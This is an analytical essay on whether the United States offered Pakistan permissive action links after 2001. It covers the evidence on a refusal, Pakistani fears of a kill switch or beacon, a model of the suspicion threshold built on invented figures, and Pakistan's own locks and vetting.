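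Advocates of sharing could argue that the United States did not need to give away its best lock, since an early coded switch reveals little about the weapon around it. But the early switches were easier to bypass, so they would have given Pakistan less protection, particularly against thieves with time and technical skill. An early switch would still have stopped a mutinous officer in a hurry, one of the dangers that most worried the Americans.

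### Whether locks would have put more weapons on alert

Pakistan's main safeguard in 2001 was probably to keep its weapons de-mated, with warheads stored apart from missiles. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who had studied American nuclear control, worried that locks would encourage Pakistan to abandon this practice. A government that trusts its locks has less reason to keep its weapons disassembled, and assembled weapons are quicker to use in a crisis with India. In that case, supplying the locks would have reduced the danger from theft but increased the danger from war.

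The worry was circulating within weeks of the attacks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied why the United States shares nuclear safety technology with some states and not others, attributes it to an essay by Lee Feinstein. The essay is from a collection that the Stanley Foundation commissioned for a conference in Virginia in October 2001. Albright raised a related concern in 2004, when NBC News reported that Americans were helping Pakistan with authorisation codes. He warned the network that such help, without great care, "could end up actually increasing the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange".

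American history gives the objection some support. When President Kennedy made further weapons for NATO allies conditional on plans to lock them, the promise of locks removed a reason for keeping the weapons in the United States. Pakistan's generals could have reasoned the same way and sent field units warheads that would otherwise have stayed in storage.

A lock, however, would have been most useful in a crisis, once Pakistan had assembled its weapons and de-mating no longer protected them. A state can also use both locks and de-mating. The Indian army probably had more influence than any lock on how ready Pakistan kept its weapons. Withholding PALs could at best delay the danger until Pakistan made its own, which Khalid Kidwai, the head of the SPD, later said his engineers had done.

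### The evidence for a Pakistani refusal

In 2007, Sanger and Broad reported that the administration had debated whether to share PALs and had decided that it could not, for legal reasons. They added that the Pakistanis suspected any American technology in their warheads of containing a kill switch, a hidden function that would let the supplier disable the weapon, but they did not report that Pakistan had refused an offer. They wrote that many government experts "favored offering" the system, which suggests that nobody had yet offered it. Dawn's summary of the article for Pakistani readers also separated the American decision from the Pakistani suspicion.

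The article's unnamed sources were American officials, who could know first-hand what their own government had decided. But unless Pakistanis had told them of the suspicion, they were assuming it, and the quoted paragraphs do not name a Pakistani who held it.

In January 2009 Sanger was more cautious still. He wrote that even if Washington had made PALs available, it was "doubtful" that the Pakistanis would have trusted the United States enough to accept them. He was judging a hypothetical offer. By then he had interviewed Kidwai at length, and Kidwai had told him that Pakistani engineers had developed a lock system as safe as the American one. If Kidwai had turned down an American lock, he would have had good reason to say so, because the refusal would have been popular in Pakistan. Sanger reports no such claim. Kidwai may have kept quiet for other reasons, but his silence is slight evidence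 against a formal rejection.

Three days after Sanger's article appeared in print, the Indian strategic analyst K. Subrahmanyam summarised it in The Times of India and presented its hypothetical as fact. He wrote that the Pakistanis "have refused to accept direct technological help" because electronic locks from the United States might contain devices to disable their weapons. Sanger had not written this, but anyone who read only the summary would reasonably conclude that Washington had made an offer.

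Some evidence from the time of the second debate suggests that Pakistan was generally reluctant to accept outside help. *U.S. Needs a Contingency Plan for Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, an October 2001 article in the Los Angeles Times by the nonproliferation analyst Jon Wolfsthal, said that Pakistan had resisted all outside attempts to help secure its nuclear materials. The article was about materials, not warheads, but a government that refuses help securing its uranium seems unlikely to accept foreign parts in its bombs. Pakistan also kept American experts out of its nuclear sites, and installing a PAL would have required closer contact with the weapons than any site visit, unless Pakistani engineers had done all the work themselves.

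The most direct testimony came much later, when Ding interviewed Neil Joeck, an American specialist on South Asia who had worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory and in government, and Feroz Hassan Khan, the retired brigadier who had served in the SPD. Joeck emphasised distrust. Khan said that the Americans asked for Pakistan's weapon designs so that they could fit the lock, and that Pakistan wanted only the general concept.

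Khan's account is technically plausible, because engineers could hardly fit a modern PAL without knowing what surrounds it. The request would have looked to the SPD like an attempt to obtain the secrets it existed to protect, even if the American engineers only wanted to fit the locks.

Khan's account is harder to reconcile with the American one. If officials had ruled that they could not share PALs, it is unclear why anybody was asking how to fit them. The conversation may have taken place before the lawyers gave their answer, or between scientists who hoped to change it. Khan may also have been describing what the Americans said they would need rather than a formal demand. He was recalling a sensitive exchange many years later, and he had served the organisation whose caution he was explaining. His account supports the view that the two sides explored the idea, but it does not show that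 Washington authorised an offer.

The nearest thing to a refusal by a named Pakistani is in Khan's published account, which says the SPD declined technology transfers. If those transfers included PALs, Pakistan had ruled them out in advance. But Khan describes a response to a broad offer of help, and he told Ding that Pakistan did want to learn the concept of the lock. The SPD seems to have objected to American hardware and to American questions about its warheads much more than to American ideas.

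Some evidence even suggests that Pakistan asked for help and the United States held back. Ding cites a 2001 article by the journalist Seymour Hersh for the Pakistani requests. This is weak support by itself, because Arms Control Wonk's *Sy Hersh and Pakistan's Nukes* (2009) praises Hersh's investigative work in general but calls his sourcing on Pakistan weak and his conclusions suspect. If Pakistan did make the requests, they would be consistent with Khan's recollection that it wanted the principle of the lock without the device.

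### Reports that the Americans supplied codes

The rumours of 2003 and the NBC News report of 2004 about authorisation codes suggest that Pakistan received something after all. So does Grotto and Hammer's account of the committee that discussed command codes in 2000.

These codes might not have been PAL codes, since unlocking a weapon and authenticating an order are separate steps. Pakistan could have adopted a system for authenticating orders without putting any hardware in a warhead, and American experts could have explained one without discussing the inside of a weapon. If NBC meant authentication codes, its report is consistent with Lewis's conclusion that Washington did not share PALs. But NBC did not explain which kind of code it meant, and a television reporter might not have distinguished between the two.

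Pakistan's Foreign Office spokesman, Masood Khan, said that the country protected its nuclear assets with its own resources and without foreign cooperation, according to Dawn's *Outside help in protecting N-assets denied* (2004). The military's chief spokesman, Major General Shaukat Sultan, told the newspaper that the report was "absolutely baseless" and denied any contact between American and Pakistani officials on the subject. These statements are poor evidence about codes because they ruled out all foreign cooperation, yet by November 2007 the Foreign Office itself acknowledged that Pakistan had received training and equipment.

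American denials need similar care. An official told the Arms Control Association in October 2001 that there had been no discussions, but Powell contradicted this within weeks. Officials who had shared PALs would also have had a strong motive to hide it, because sharing them would have broken the law. The claim that Washington withheld PALs has better support than these denials, because it also came from Agnew and the scientists who wanted to share the locks. They complained that the government would not do so, and they had nothing to gain by making that up.

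### Whether general principles passed across

Short of giving Pakistan a lock, American experts could have explained how coded locks work in general and left the Pakistanis to design their own. This would have fit what Khan said Pakistan wanted. It would also have resembled the "negative guidance" that American scientists had given France, in which experts say only whether the other side's ideas are on the right track.

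No named participant has confirmed that this happened. Sanger wrote that nobody would discuss what role, if any, the United States had played in the design of Pakistan's locks, and then mentioned the French case as "a possible guide". He cited no Pakistani or American witness for this suggestion. The unnamed official who spoke to Reuters in 2004 is the closest to a first-hand source. He said the Americans had held general discussions with the Pakistanis about how they safeguarded nuclear material. He did not mention locks, and he denied direct involvement with the weapons in the same interview.

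Pakistan could also have learned the basic idea without American help. Judging by its title, Caldwell's 1987 article in an academic journal described PALs. The main principle is to interrupt the arming circuit with a coded switch and bury the switch where a thief could not easily bypass it. If Pakistan's locks resembled American ones, that would therefore prove little about what passed between the two governments.

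### How much the record can bear

The American decision not to share is the best-supported part of the story. It appears in the 2007 article, agrees with what officials said about the law in 2001 and 2004, and matches Lewis's later finding that the help did not extend to the warhead itself. Pakistani distrust is also well supported, by Joeck, Khan's published account and the SPD's refusal to let Americans see its sites. Lewis gives both causes in his 2010 paper, writing that "US law and Pakistani sensitivities" limited the cooperation.

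Neither a formal offer of PALs nor a formal rejection has been established. The lack of paperwork doesn't settle whether the locks were offered and refused, because Pakistani officials preferred to refuse requests before they became official. When the CIA wanted to interview A. Q. Khan, they told it not to waste its time submitting a formal request, and Sanger writes that they answered most American requests about the nuclear programme the same way. An American who raised PALs over dinner and got such a reply would have had no formal offer or refusal to record. A declassified memorandum recording an offer and refusal, or a participant who could name the meeting where they took place, would change this conclusion.

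Washington had decided that it could not legally share PALs, and that was enough to prevent a transfer whatever Pakistan thought. On present evidence, it is therefore misleading to cite Pakistani suspicion as the reason the transfer failed. Suspicion might still have prevented a transfer if Washington had decided differently, at least if the Americans had insisted on supplying the device or on seeing the warhead that would hold it. An offer of the general concept alone might have had a better chance, because Khan says that is what the Pakistanis wanted.

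## Why did Pakistan expect a trap, and could a supplied lock have hidden one?

If American lawyers had cleared PALs for export, SPD officers would have had to decide whether to put a foreign device inside weapons they were hiding from foreigners. American conduct over the previous quarter-century gave them good reason to suspect the supplier. The engineering supports their suspicion less well, because a hidden kill switch, though possible, would have been awkward to trigger from a distance, and a beacon's signal would have been hard to get out of a bunker. But Pakistan could not have ruled out either by inspecting the lock, and even a small doubt could have justified a refusal.

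### What Pakistani officers remembered in 2001

Pakistan's distrust of the United States predates its nuclear weapons. In *Pakistan’s Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons*, Mahmud Ali Durrani (2004), a retired major general who once ran Pakistan's largest arms manufacturer, writes that the 1965 war with India left Pakistan weakened and disillusioned with the United States, its traditional ally. The United States had stopped arms deliveries to both sides, which hurt Pakistan more because its forces relied on American equipment. Pakistan then began a long effort to make its own conventional arms. Durrani adds that in 1971 neither the United States nor China could deter India from helping East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh.

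The nuclear quarrel began soon afterwards. Khan, the former SPD officer, writes that the United States tried from the mid-1970s to block Pakistan's programme and that every attempt failed. American officials may have considered force. The British journalist Adrian Levy told Democracy Now! (2007), an American news programme, that the CIA and the Pentagon once looked at sending a team to destroy the programme, and that the idea came up in a meeting with General Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two presidents. Nothing in Levy's account suggests that anyone approved the operation.

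Sanctions did more to make Pakistan distrust Washington, because Washington imposed them when it didn't need Pakistan's help and relaxed them when it did. President Carter cut off most aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December made Pakistan valuable again, and aid soon resumed. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 then required the President to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, but in October 1990, after the troops had left, President George H. W. Bush declined, which ended most aid. Washington imposed more sanctions after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted many of them within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when it needed Pakistan again.

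A Pakistani officer could conclude from this that an American lock fitted in 2002, when the two governments were working together against the Taliban, would still be inside the warhead when they next fell out. According to Khan, Pakistan had also kept its programme quiet partly because publicity could trigger the American laws and cost it aid. The people Washington would have asked to describe the warheads had spent years in a system that punished disclosure.

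They also feared an attack on their nuclear sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan expected India to try the same against the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near the Indian border, and put air and ground defences around it. Khan writes that Indian plans for such a strike leaked to the press in the mid-1980s. He also believes that India designed a large military exercise in the winter of 1986–87 to create an excuse for the strike. To officers who remembered this, a beacon would have been dangerous even if the Americans never meant to attack, because India could have learned where weapons were stored.

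Colin Powell's public offer of technical assistance at the end of October 2001 came at a bad time. In the New Yorker issue dated 5 November, Seymour Hersh alleged that an elite Pentagon unit, trained to find and disarm other countries' nuclear weapons, had explored plans for an operation in Pakistan. Critics have questioned Hersh's sourcing on Pakistan, but the story could increase Pakistani distrust even if it was false. Khan cites it among the reports that convinced Pakistanis they must protect their nuclear sites "as much from allies as from hostile groups".

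### What later events added

Several of the reasons people now give for Pakistani suspicion arose after the American debate over PALs ended. They cannot explain how Pakistan would have answered an offer in 2001, but they help explain why the suspicion lasted.

One reason Pakistan expected a trap was the American turn towards India. Perkovich (2011), in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan: Issues and Implications*, told a panel that the United States had bent international nonproliferation rules in India's favour over the previous five years. He pointed to the agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation and to sales of conventional weapons. Many Pakistanis concluded that the United States had sided with India. They feared that if Americans gained more access to Pakistan's nuclear complex, they would learn details that they could exploit themselves or pass to India. This fear applied even to a lock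 that nobody had tampered with, because an American engineer who helped to fit it in good faith would still have learned something about a Pakistani warhead.

Reports of plans to seize the arsenal also continued. In November 2009 Hersh wrote that the Obama administration was negotiating for American units to help guard Pakistan's weapons in a crisis. General Tariq Majid, chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, replied that there was "absolutely no question" of giving any foreigner access to sensitive information about the weapons. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, also doubted the story. He wrote on Arms Control Wonk that Pakistan's military had rebuffed offers of close help because it did not trust Americans near its "crown jewels". He suggested that reports of seizure plans might have contributed to those refusals. Earlier that year he had said that such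 plans, if they existed, would probably fail and end in "multiple mushroom clouds".

The reports were partly based on fact. Lewis notes that the United States has Nuclear Emergency Search Teams, which train to deploy quickly if a nuclear weapon goes missing, and that the government has declassified some of their exercises. He thought it important for Pakistani officials to believe that these teams would never operate against a host's wishes. Lewis argues that some remarks by senior Americans made it look as if Washington would eventually want to extend its own security to the stockpile. He quotes Secretary of State Hillary Clinton complaining that Pakistan's leaders showed too little "outrage or concern" about the danger of jihadists getting the weapons.

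On 2 May 2011, American troops flew by helicopter to Abbottabad, the town that houses Pakistan's military academy, killed Osama bin Laden, and left before the Pakistani air force could intercept them. Washington had not warned Pakistan. Attacking dozens of weapons in guarded, scattered stores would be very different from raiding one house, but the raid showed that the United States would send troops into Pakistan without permission once it knew where to send them. Finding bin Laden had taken almost ten years. A working beacon hidden in a lock would have revealed a warhead's location.

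In September 2013 The Washington Post reported, from leaked budget documents, that American intelligence agencies had stepped up their surveillance of Pakistan's arsenal. In *Nuclear mistrust*, a reader's letter to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, Amjed Jaaved (2013) took the report as a sign of pressure to neutralise the nuclear programme. He guessed that Washington wanted Pakistan to agree "at least" to American PALs on its warheads. One letter can't establish what the SPD thought, but it shows that a Pakistani could see the PAL as a concession the Americans wanted to extract, even though American advocates of sharing had seen it as a favour their government was withholding.

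### Who spoke of a kill switch, and who of a beacon

The general distrust is well documented, but the specific fear of a rigged lock is not. The earliest clear mention of a kill switch appears to be in the passage Lewis reproduced from a 2007 New York Times article. That passage does not mention tracking. The newspaper held the story for years, as Columbia Journalism Review complained, so its sources may have described the suspicion well before it was published.

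The origin of the beacon claim is harder to trace. David Sanger has also written about American devices that might track or disable the weapons, and the idea of tracking seems to have entered the story through him. In 2010 Lewis referred to a kill switch or other "Trojan-horse like features", which could include a beacon. None of these accounts names a Pakistani who feared a beacon.

Durrani and Khan both wrote at length about nuclear security with help from the SPD, but neither mentions either device. Durrani interviewed the SPD's top officials and recommended more cooperation with the American Departments of Energy and Defense, as long as Pakistan could learn American methods without revealing its military secrets. His silence about sabotage is weak evidence, since the American laboratory Sandia published his study. Khan could write more freely in 2009, and he explained that a recipient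 might object to a PAL because it would have to share details of its weapon design, and "no country shares such secrets."

Lewis similarly thought that public discussion had focused on kill switches, while Pakistani officials may have had more "quotidian" worries about revealing sensitive information. Khalid Kidwai apparently said much the same. Khan cites a lecture by Kidwai and an interview with him as sources for the statement that Pakistan jealously guards its nuclear locations and practices from outside influence or knowledge.

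Khan adds that Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign-made sensors at any of its sensitive sites, although it could use them at bridges and other choke points. A radiation sensor at a gate cannot switch off a warhead, so Pakistan probably feared that it might observe or report something. That worry is closer to the fear of a beacon than of a kill switch. The "kill switch" of 2007 may therefore have been an American official's shorthand for a broader Pakistani fear of exposure.

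### What a hidden kill switch would need

A hidden function that disables a weapon needs access to the arming circuit, a trigger, and a way for the trigger to reach it. A PAL is already part of that circuit, and some types also contain a mechanism that disables the weapon after too many wrong codes. A dishonest supplier of those types would only need to add a second, secret way to activate that mechanism.

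The difficult part of using a hidden trap would be getting a trigger signal to it. A radio command would need a receiver and some kind of antenna inside or near the weapon's metal casing. The signal would probably not reach a weapon in an underground store. It would be more likely to reach one that Pakistan had moved to an airfield or a missile launcher, but the Americans would have to transmit strongly enough, and in time, to weapons whose positions they might not know. An inspector could also look for the receiver and antenna.

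A secret code could arrive through the lock's ordinary code channel instead. But Pakistan would have issued the codes, so the Americans would have needed an agent at the launch site or a way to insert false messages into Pakistani communications. The second method was at least conceivable, because Durrani writes that a lone pilot would receive the full arming code in flight, probably by radio. But an enemy who could forge that message could also block or corrupt it, which would keep the weapon locked even without a kill switch. Any PAL, including one Pakistan built itself, has this weakness because it keeps the weapon locked until the right code arrives.

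The supplier could also sabotage the lock without needing to send it a signal, by building it to work on the test bench but fail in the conditions of a real launch. However, the supplier could not choose when the lock would fail. Every weapon with such a lock would be a dud from the day Pakistan fitted it, even in a war in which Washington was on Pakistan's side. Pakistan could have looked for this fault by flying the lock in a dummy warhead during one of its regular missile tests and examining the data.

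A hidden timer would not need a signal either, but the supplier would have to set it years ahead without knowing when a war would come. A secret master code would be easier to build and harder to find than any of these, but it would unlock the weapon, and a supplier that feared Pakistan's bomb would want to keep it locked.

Hiding a kill switch would also have been risky for the Americans. If Pakistani engineers had found it, Pakistan would presumably have ended all nuclear cooperation with Washington, and the SPD might have dispersed its weapons. Anyone else who learned about the switch, including India, could have tried to use it. These risks make a kill switch less likely, but a supplier who thinks discovery is unlikely may accept them.

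### What a beacon would need

A beacon needs power, a transmitter and a way for the signal to get out. Power may be the smallest problem, since American PALs reportedly have their own long-lived power source. Getting the signal out is harder, because earth, reinforced concrete and steel all weaken radio waves. A small transmitter inside a sealed casing in a bunker would be very hard to detect from a satellite or an aircraft.

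The beacon could stay silent until someone moved the weapon. Pakistan could have blocked its signal fairly cheaply by carrying the weapon in a closed metal container, even without knowing whether a beacon existed or how it worked. Khan says that the SPD already used special theft- and tamper-proof vehicles and containers for nuclear transport, but it is unknown whether they also blocked radio signals. The protection would have ended when crews took the weapon out to mount it on an aircraft or missile, and by then Pakistan would have been close to war.

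Even an unreliable beacon could do serious harm, because secrecy is one of the arsenal's main defences. Lewis writes that Pakistan depends on hiding the number, status and location of its weapons, almost certainly practises deception about them, and probably keeps American intelligence from knowing them with much confidence. One successful transmission could reveal the location of a store that held many weapons, and Pakistan might not notice that this had happened.

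Buying locks would also have revealed information about the arsenal, even if they contained no hidden transmitter. In 2010, published estimates ranged from about 60 to 120 warheads. Washington could have narrowed that range considerably from an order for 90 locks and some spares. Requests for repairs could have shown which types of weapon were in service and how long they had been assembled. Pakistan could have ordered too many or too few locks to obscure the count, but each exchange with the supplier would still have revealed something.

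### Why opening the lock would not settle the matter

Pakistani engineers could have tested a sample lock by entering codes, which would have shown that it opened to the right code and stayed shut for the wrong codes they tried. But these tests could miss a hidden function triggered by only one specific input. There are a trillion possible twelve-digit codes, and an engineer entering one per second would need almost 32,000 years to test them all. If the lock disabled itself after a few wrong codes, the search would end almost at once. The trigger might also be something other than a code, such as a temperature, a radio signal or a sequence of voltages.

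The engineers could have opened the device instead, but American designers had tried to thwart anyone who did that. They reportedly disguised the appearance and markings of one early coded switch so that nobody could work out its purpose without the manual. Such a disguise, like the protective skin on later weapons, would have hindered a suspicious owner as much as a thief. If Washington had supplied the drawings and manuals, the engineers could have checked the device against them, but they would still have been relying on a supplier they distrusted.

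Taking apart some of the locks would not have proved that the rest were safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that Pakistan bought 100 locks and took apart ten chosen at random, and that its engineers could recognise a doctored one. If the supplier had tampered with half of the batch, the engineers would have a less than 0.1 per cent chance of missing every bad lock. If it had tampered with only three, they would miss all three about 73 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a plan to disable much of an arsenal, which requires many bad locks, but poorly against beacons, because a handful could reveal the locations of several stores.

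An old lock would have been easier to check. A Pakistani engineer could have traced every wire and moving part of a simple electromechanical switch, whereas a modern electronic lock may contain thousands of components and instructions stored in memory. The simple switch would therefore have been easier for Pakistan to trust, but also easier for a skilled thief to bypass.

Inspection is still useful, because it might uncover a hidden function and a clean result should lower a buyer's suspicion. But a clean result shows only that the inspectors found nothing with the methods they used, and the people who built the device would have known those methods at least as well as the inspectors did.

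### What Crypto AG shows about American conduct

The United States secretly rigged security equipment that it sold to other governments. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, largely from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and its West German counterpart had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold weakened machines to many governments, which allowed American and German analysts to read their messages, while certain friendly states received secure versions. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

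According to the Post, Pakistan and India were both customers. Its account does not establish whether Pakistan ever used the machines for nuclear matters. Still, the Pakistani government had bought a security product that served the CIA, even though it came from a neutral country.

The details fit Pakistan's supposed fear well. The weakness was in the cipher's mathematics, so a customer could open the machine, find all the parts in order and still miss it. The machines also hid messages from most other countries, as their buyers wanted. According to the Post, Syrian traffic suddenly became unreadable in the 1970s after a company engineer fixed the flaws in Syria's machines without authorization. The company fired him. So skilled people could find the weakness, but for decades most customers did not find it or could not prove it.

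SPD officers in 2001 could not have known all this, but they had some warning. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of espionage, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the company's machines. An officer responsible for protecting state secrets might well have read about either case.

Crypto AG is stronger evidence that the Americans were willing to rig equipment than of what a rigged lock could do. Its customers used the cipher machines to broadcast the material the CIA wanted, so the agency only had to listen. A lock in a bunker transmits nothing, so to exploit it the Americans would have had to get a command in or a signal out, and those steps are what make rigging a PAL difficult. The potential damage is also different, since the cipher machines leaked secrets for years while still working, but a successful kill switch could decide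 a war on the day it was first used.

### Why Pakistan accepted American fighters

Pakistan accepted some American systems that could be turned against it. It has flown American F-16 fighters since the early 1980s, and analysts have long counted them among the aircraft that might carry its nuclear weapons. Pakistan also learned the risk of depending on American equipment when aid stopped in 1990. The United States kept 28 F-16s that Pakistan had been paying for, and the two governments did not settle the dispute until 1998.

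Pakistan nevertheless bought F-16s again, agreeing in 2006 to take 18 new ones on unusually strict terms. John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, described the terms to Congress that July. Pakistan was to keep the aircraft apart from those of other countries, limit access to them and get American approval before flying them abroad. American personnel were to watch over the technology. In 2019 the Pentagon proposed a further $125 million in support, which would pay for staff to monitor the aircraft around the clock.

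Pakistan's acceptance of American monitors beside its best fighters is weaker evidence against the story of Pakistani suspicion than it looks, because the F-16 differs from a PAL in ways that matter to a wary buyer. Pakistani pilots fly the aircraft every week, so many faults would appear in peacetime, whereas nobody can fully test a nuclear weapon without exploding it. The monitoring is also open. Pakistan knows the conditions, can decide what to keep away from the monitors and can use other aircraft for work that it wants to hide.

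The monitors do not need to see a warhead either. Pakistan also had other ways to deliver its warheads besides the F-16s. Durrani expected missiles to remain the core of the nuclear force, and by 2004 he could list six types in the Hatf series, with ranges from about 50 to 2,200 kilometres. If Washington grounded the F-16s by withholding spare parts, Pakistan would lose valuable aircraft but keep its deterrent, whereas a kill switch in every PAL could disable the warheads on both aircraft and missiles.

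Pakistan also had no home-made fighter as good as the F-16 in 2006, whereas it had, or was about to have, its own locks. The F-16 purchase therefore suggests that Pakistan would accept a known American hold over a system if the system was useful enough, had no equal substitute, and could be lost with limited damage. An American PAL met the last two conditions less well.

### How small a suspicion is enough to refuse

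A rough calculation shows why a government might refuse a lock it thinks probably has no hidden trap. All the figures are invented. Suppose that without any lock, the risk of someone using a Pakistani weapon without authority is 0.1 per cent a year. An American lock would cut that risk by 90 per cent, to 0.01 per cent. A home-made lock would cut it by 70 per cent, to 0.03 per cent. Choosing the American lock over the home-made one would therefore lower the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

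Now suppose that the chance of a war in which the United States would use a backdoor is 1 per cent a year, and that losing the arsenal in that war would be exactly as bad for Pakistan as an unauthorised explosion. If Pakistan thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the American lock contains a kill switch, the expected yearly danger is 2 per cent of 1 per cent, which is also 0.02 percentage points. The better lock and the suspicion then cancel out. The general rule for equal losses is:

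*highest acceptable suspicion = (yearly risk without a lock × difference in effectiveness) ÷ yearly chance that the supplier uses a backdoor*

With these figures Pakistan should refuse if its suspicion is above 2 per cent, even though it would then be up to 98 per cent confident that the lock was clean. If it has no lock of its own, the American one lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. Other assumptions move it further:

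| Change to the example | Highest acceptable suspicion |
|---|---|
| None (home-made lock available) | 2% |
| Pakistan has no lock of its own | 9% |
| Home-made lock cuts the risk by 85% instead of 70% | 0.5% |
| Washington would use the backdoor in only half of such wars | 4% |
| Losing the arsenal in war is half as bad as an unauthorised explosion | 4% |
| Risk without a lock is 1% a year instead of 0.1% | 20% |

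The last line accounts for much of the disagreement between the two governments. Many American experts rated the risk of theft or mutiny far higher than Kidwai and his colleagues did, and the higher that risk, the more suspicion about a lock a sensible buyer should tolerate. Washington would also have known whether its lock was clean. An American official who knew that it was could see only the benefit and might put a refusal down to paranoia, but a Pakistani who did not know this could reasonably refuse the same device.

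The two countries would also have faced different losses. Both would benefit from a better lock, but Pakistan alone would suffer if a kill switch disabled its weapons while it was fighting for survival. The lock would therefore look better to Washington than to Islamabad, even if they agreed on how likely each outcome was.

The example leaves out accidental jamming. A lock that jams in a war does the same damage as one that an enemy disables, and engineers building their first lock may make more mistakes than a laboratory with forty years of practice. If the home-made lock had an extra 1 per cent chance of jamming when Pakistan needed the weapon, the American lock's advantage would grow by a further 0.01 percentage points a year and the threshold would rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

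The example also omits some reasons to refuse a lock. A beacon could do harm in peacetime, but the example counts no peacetime loss. Storing weapons in pieces already lowers the risk of unauthorised use, so a lock would reduce that risk by less. Officers who distrust a lock might also bypass it as a crisis builds, losing its protection without gaining assurance that the weapon will work.

The model also assumes that war and unauthorised use are unrelated, although a crisis with India would raise the danger of both. That strengthens the case for having some lock on the weapons before a crisis starts, but it doesn't help decide between an American lock and a Pakistani one. Pakistan's suspicion isn't fixed either, since inspection could reduce it and a new quarrel with Washington could suddenly increase it.

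The timing of an offer would have mattered a great deal. If Pakistan had no coded lock soon after September 11, then in the example it could have accepted an American one even if it put the chance of a trap as high as 9 per cent. Once its own engineers had produced a tolerable lock, that limit would have fallen to 2 per cent, and each improvement to the Pakistani design would have lowered it further.

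## What did Pakistan build instead, and what is known of how well it works?

Pakistan says that it has fitted its own coded locks to all its warheads, that nobody can release a weapon alone, and that it keeps the weapons disassembled until it needs them. It also has a dedicated force to guard the sites and a vetting programme for the staff. Outsiders can see some of the fences, but none has reported examining a lock. These measures have probably worked well in peacetime. A war with India would test them harder, because Pakistan would have to assemble its weapons and move them.

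### The locks and the codes

Samar Mubarakmand, the weapons scientist, told a private television network in 2004 that every Pakistani warhead now had a code lock. Khalid Kidwai, the head of the SPD, confirmed this publicly in November 2006. *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, a 2007 article by Luongo and Salik, cites both statements and adds that the weapons originally had no such locks. David Sanger, who heard the same claim from Kidwai, calls the devices "Pak-PALs".

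Neither official is on record saying how long the code is, whether wrong guesses disable the weapon, or how deep inside the warhead the lock sits. The name could therefore cover anything from a lock as simple as an early American switch to one as hard to bypass as Category F.

Feroz Khan, a former SPD officer, is more cautious than Kidwai. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), he writes that Pakistani warheads "likely have some codes" built in when technicians assemble them. The weapon would work only after the National Command Authority approved its use and the SPD released the codes for insertion. Kidwai told Sanger that the Pakistani lock was as safe as the American one, but Khan doubts that Pakistan's control technology matches what the Americans and Soviets had in the Cold War. Khan may have written "likely" to protect secrets, but he had little reason to play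 down his former employer's technology.

According to Luongo and Salik, two people, and in some cases three, must authenticate the codes that release a weapon. This guards against one rogue officer but gives less protection against two who collude, or against a superior who can give orders to both.

All these claims come from a small group. Mubarakmand helped build the weapons, Kidwai ran the SPD, and Salik and Khan both served in it. They were well placed to know, but they also had reason to reassure foreigners. An article that repeats Kidwai's statement does not independently confirm that the lock exists. Pakistan probably does have some kind of coded lock, though how good it is remains unknown. The United States was ordering simple ones in 1962, and engineers who could build a nuclear warhead could presumably build a coded switch.

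No named participant has confirmed that American advice shaped the locks. Khan says only that the SPD studied the command systems of all the major powers before it built its own.

### Guards, storage and vetting

In 2007 the SPD's security division had 9,000 to 10,000 people under a two-star general. It oversaw the inner perimeter of each site. Further out, Pakistan had strengthened the fences and installed cameras and electronic sensors, and counter-intelligence teams looked for threats from outside. Air defences protected some facilities. Inspectors made regular and surprise visits to compare the amount of nuclear material produced with the amounts in stock and in waste.

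Outsiders can check some of this from satellite images. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes six earth-covered bunkers behind several layers of security and armed guards near an ordnance factory at Wah, northwest of Islamabad. Experts have long suspected that the Wah factories help produce warheads. Satellite images cannot show what the bunkers contain or whether the guards are reliable.

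De-mated storage is harder to verify. Mubarakmand said in 2013 that a Pakistani warhead is "assembled only at the eleventh hour", while Kidwai has said that assembly could be very quick. Both may be right, but the faster the SPD can bring the parts together, the less time its leaders would have to stop a group that had seized the parts and the vehicles to move them.

Vetting has to cover a large workforce. According to Kidwai's figures from the late 2000s, about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, and about 2,000 of them had critical knowledge. Anyone assigned to a sensitive task needs clearance from the SPD and three intelligence agencies, which look into the person's family, education and political leanings. Luongo and Salik describe new checks every two years or whenever a person changes jobs, with random checks in between. Khan, writing in 2009, describes annual, semi-annual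 and quarterly reviews, under separate programmes for soldiers and civilians. Pakistan may have tightened the rules between the two accounts, or the interval may depend on the post.

Even good vetting can miss dangerous people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in every thousand of the 70,000 would help extremists, and that the checks catch 90 per cent of them. The SPD would find 63 and miss seven. If the checks also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the loyal staff, investigators would have to tell the 63 apart from about 700 innocent colleagues.

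Many American officials at the time believed that some officers in one of the three agencies, Inter-Services Intelligence, sympathised with the Taliban. Retired staff are another weak point, as the case of Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood showed. The SPD keeps records on them, and Pakistan has found some scientists new work inside the programme. Luongo and Salik expected this to become harder as the programme filled up and more people left it.

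### How a war would strain the system

Khan borrows a paradox from Scott Sagan. Dispersed nuclear weapons are more likely to survive an attack than weapons in storage, but they are also more exposed to theft, accident and unauthorised launch. Khan expects that in a war Pakistan would accept the lower safety of dispersal.

Pakistan might have little time to choose. Its planners worry about "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for a quick invasion, limited enough not to provoke a nuclear response. As Kidwai understood the plan, India would send in eight or nine brigades within two to four days. In response, Pakistan introduced the Nasr in 2011, a battlefield missile for use against troops, with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres.

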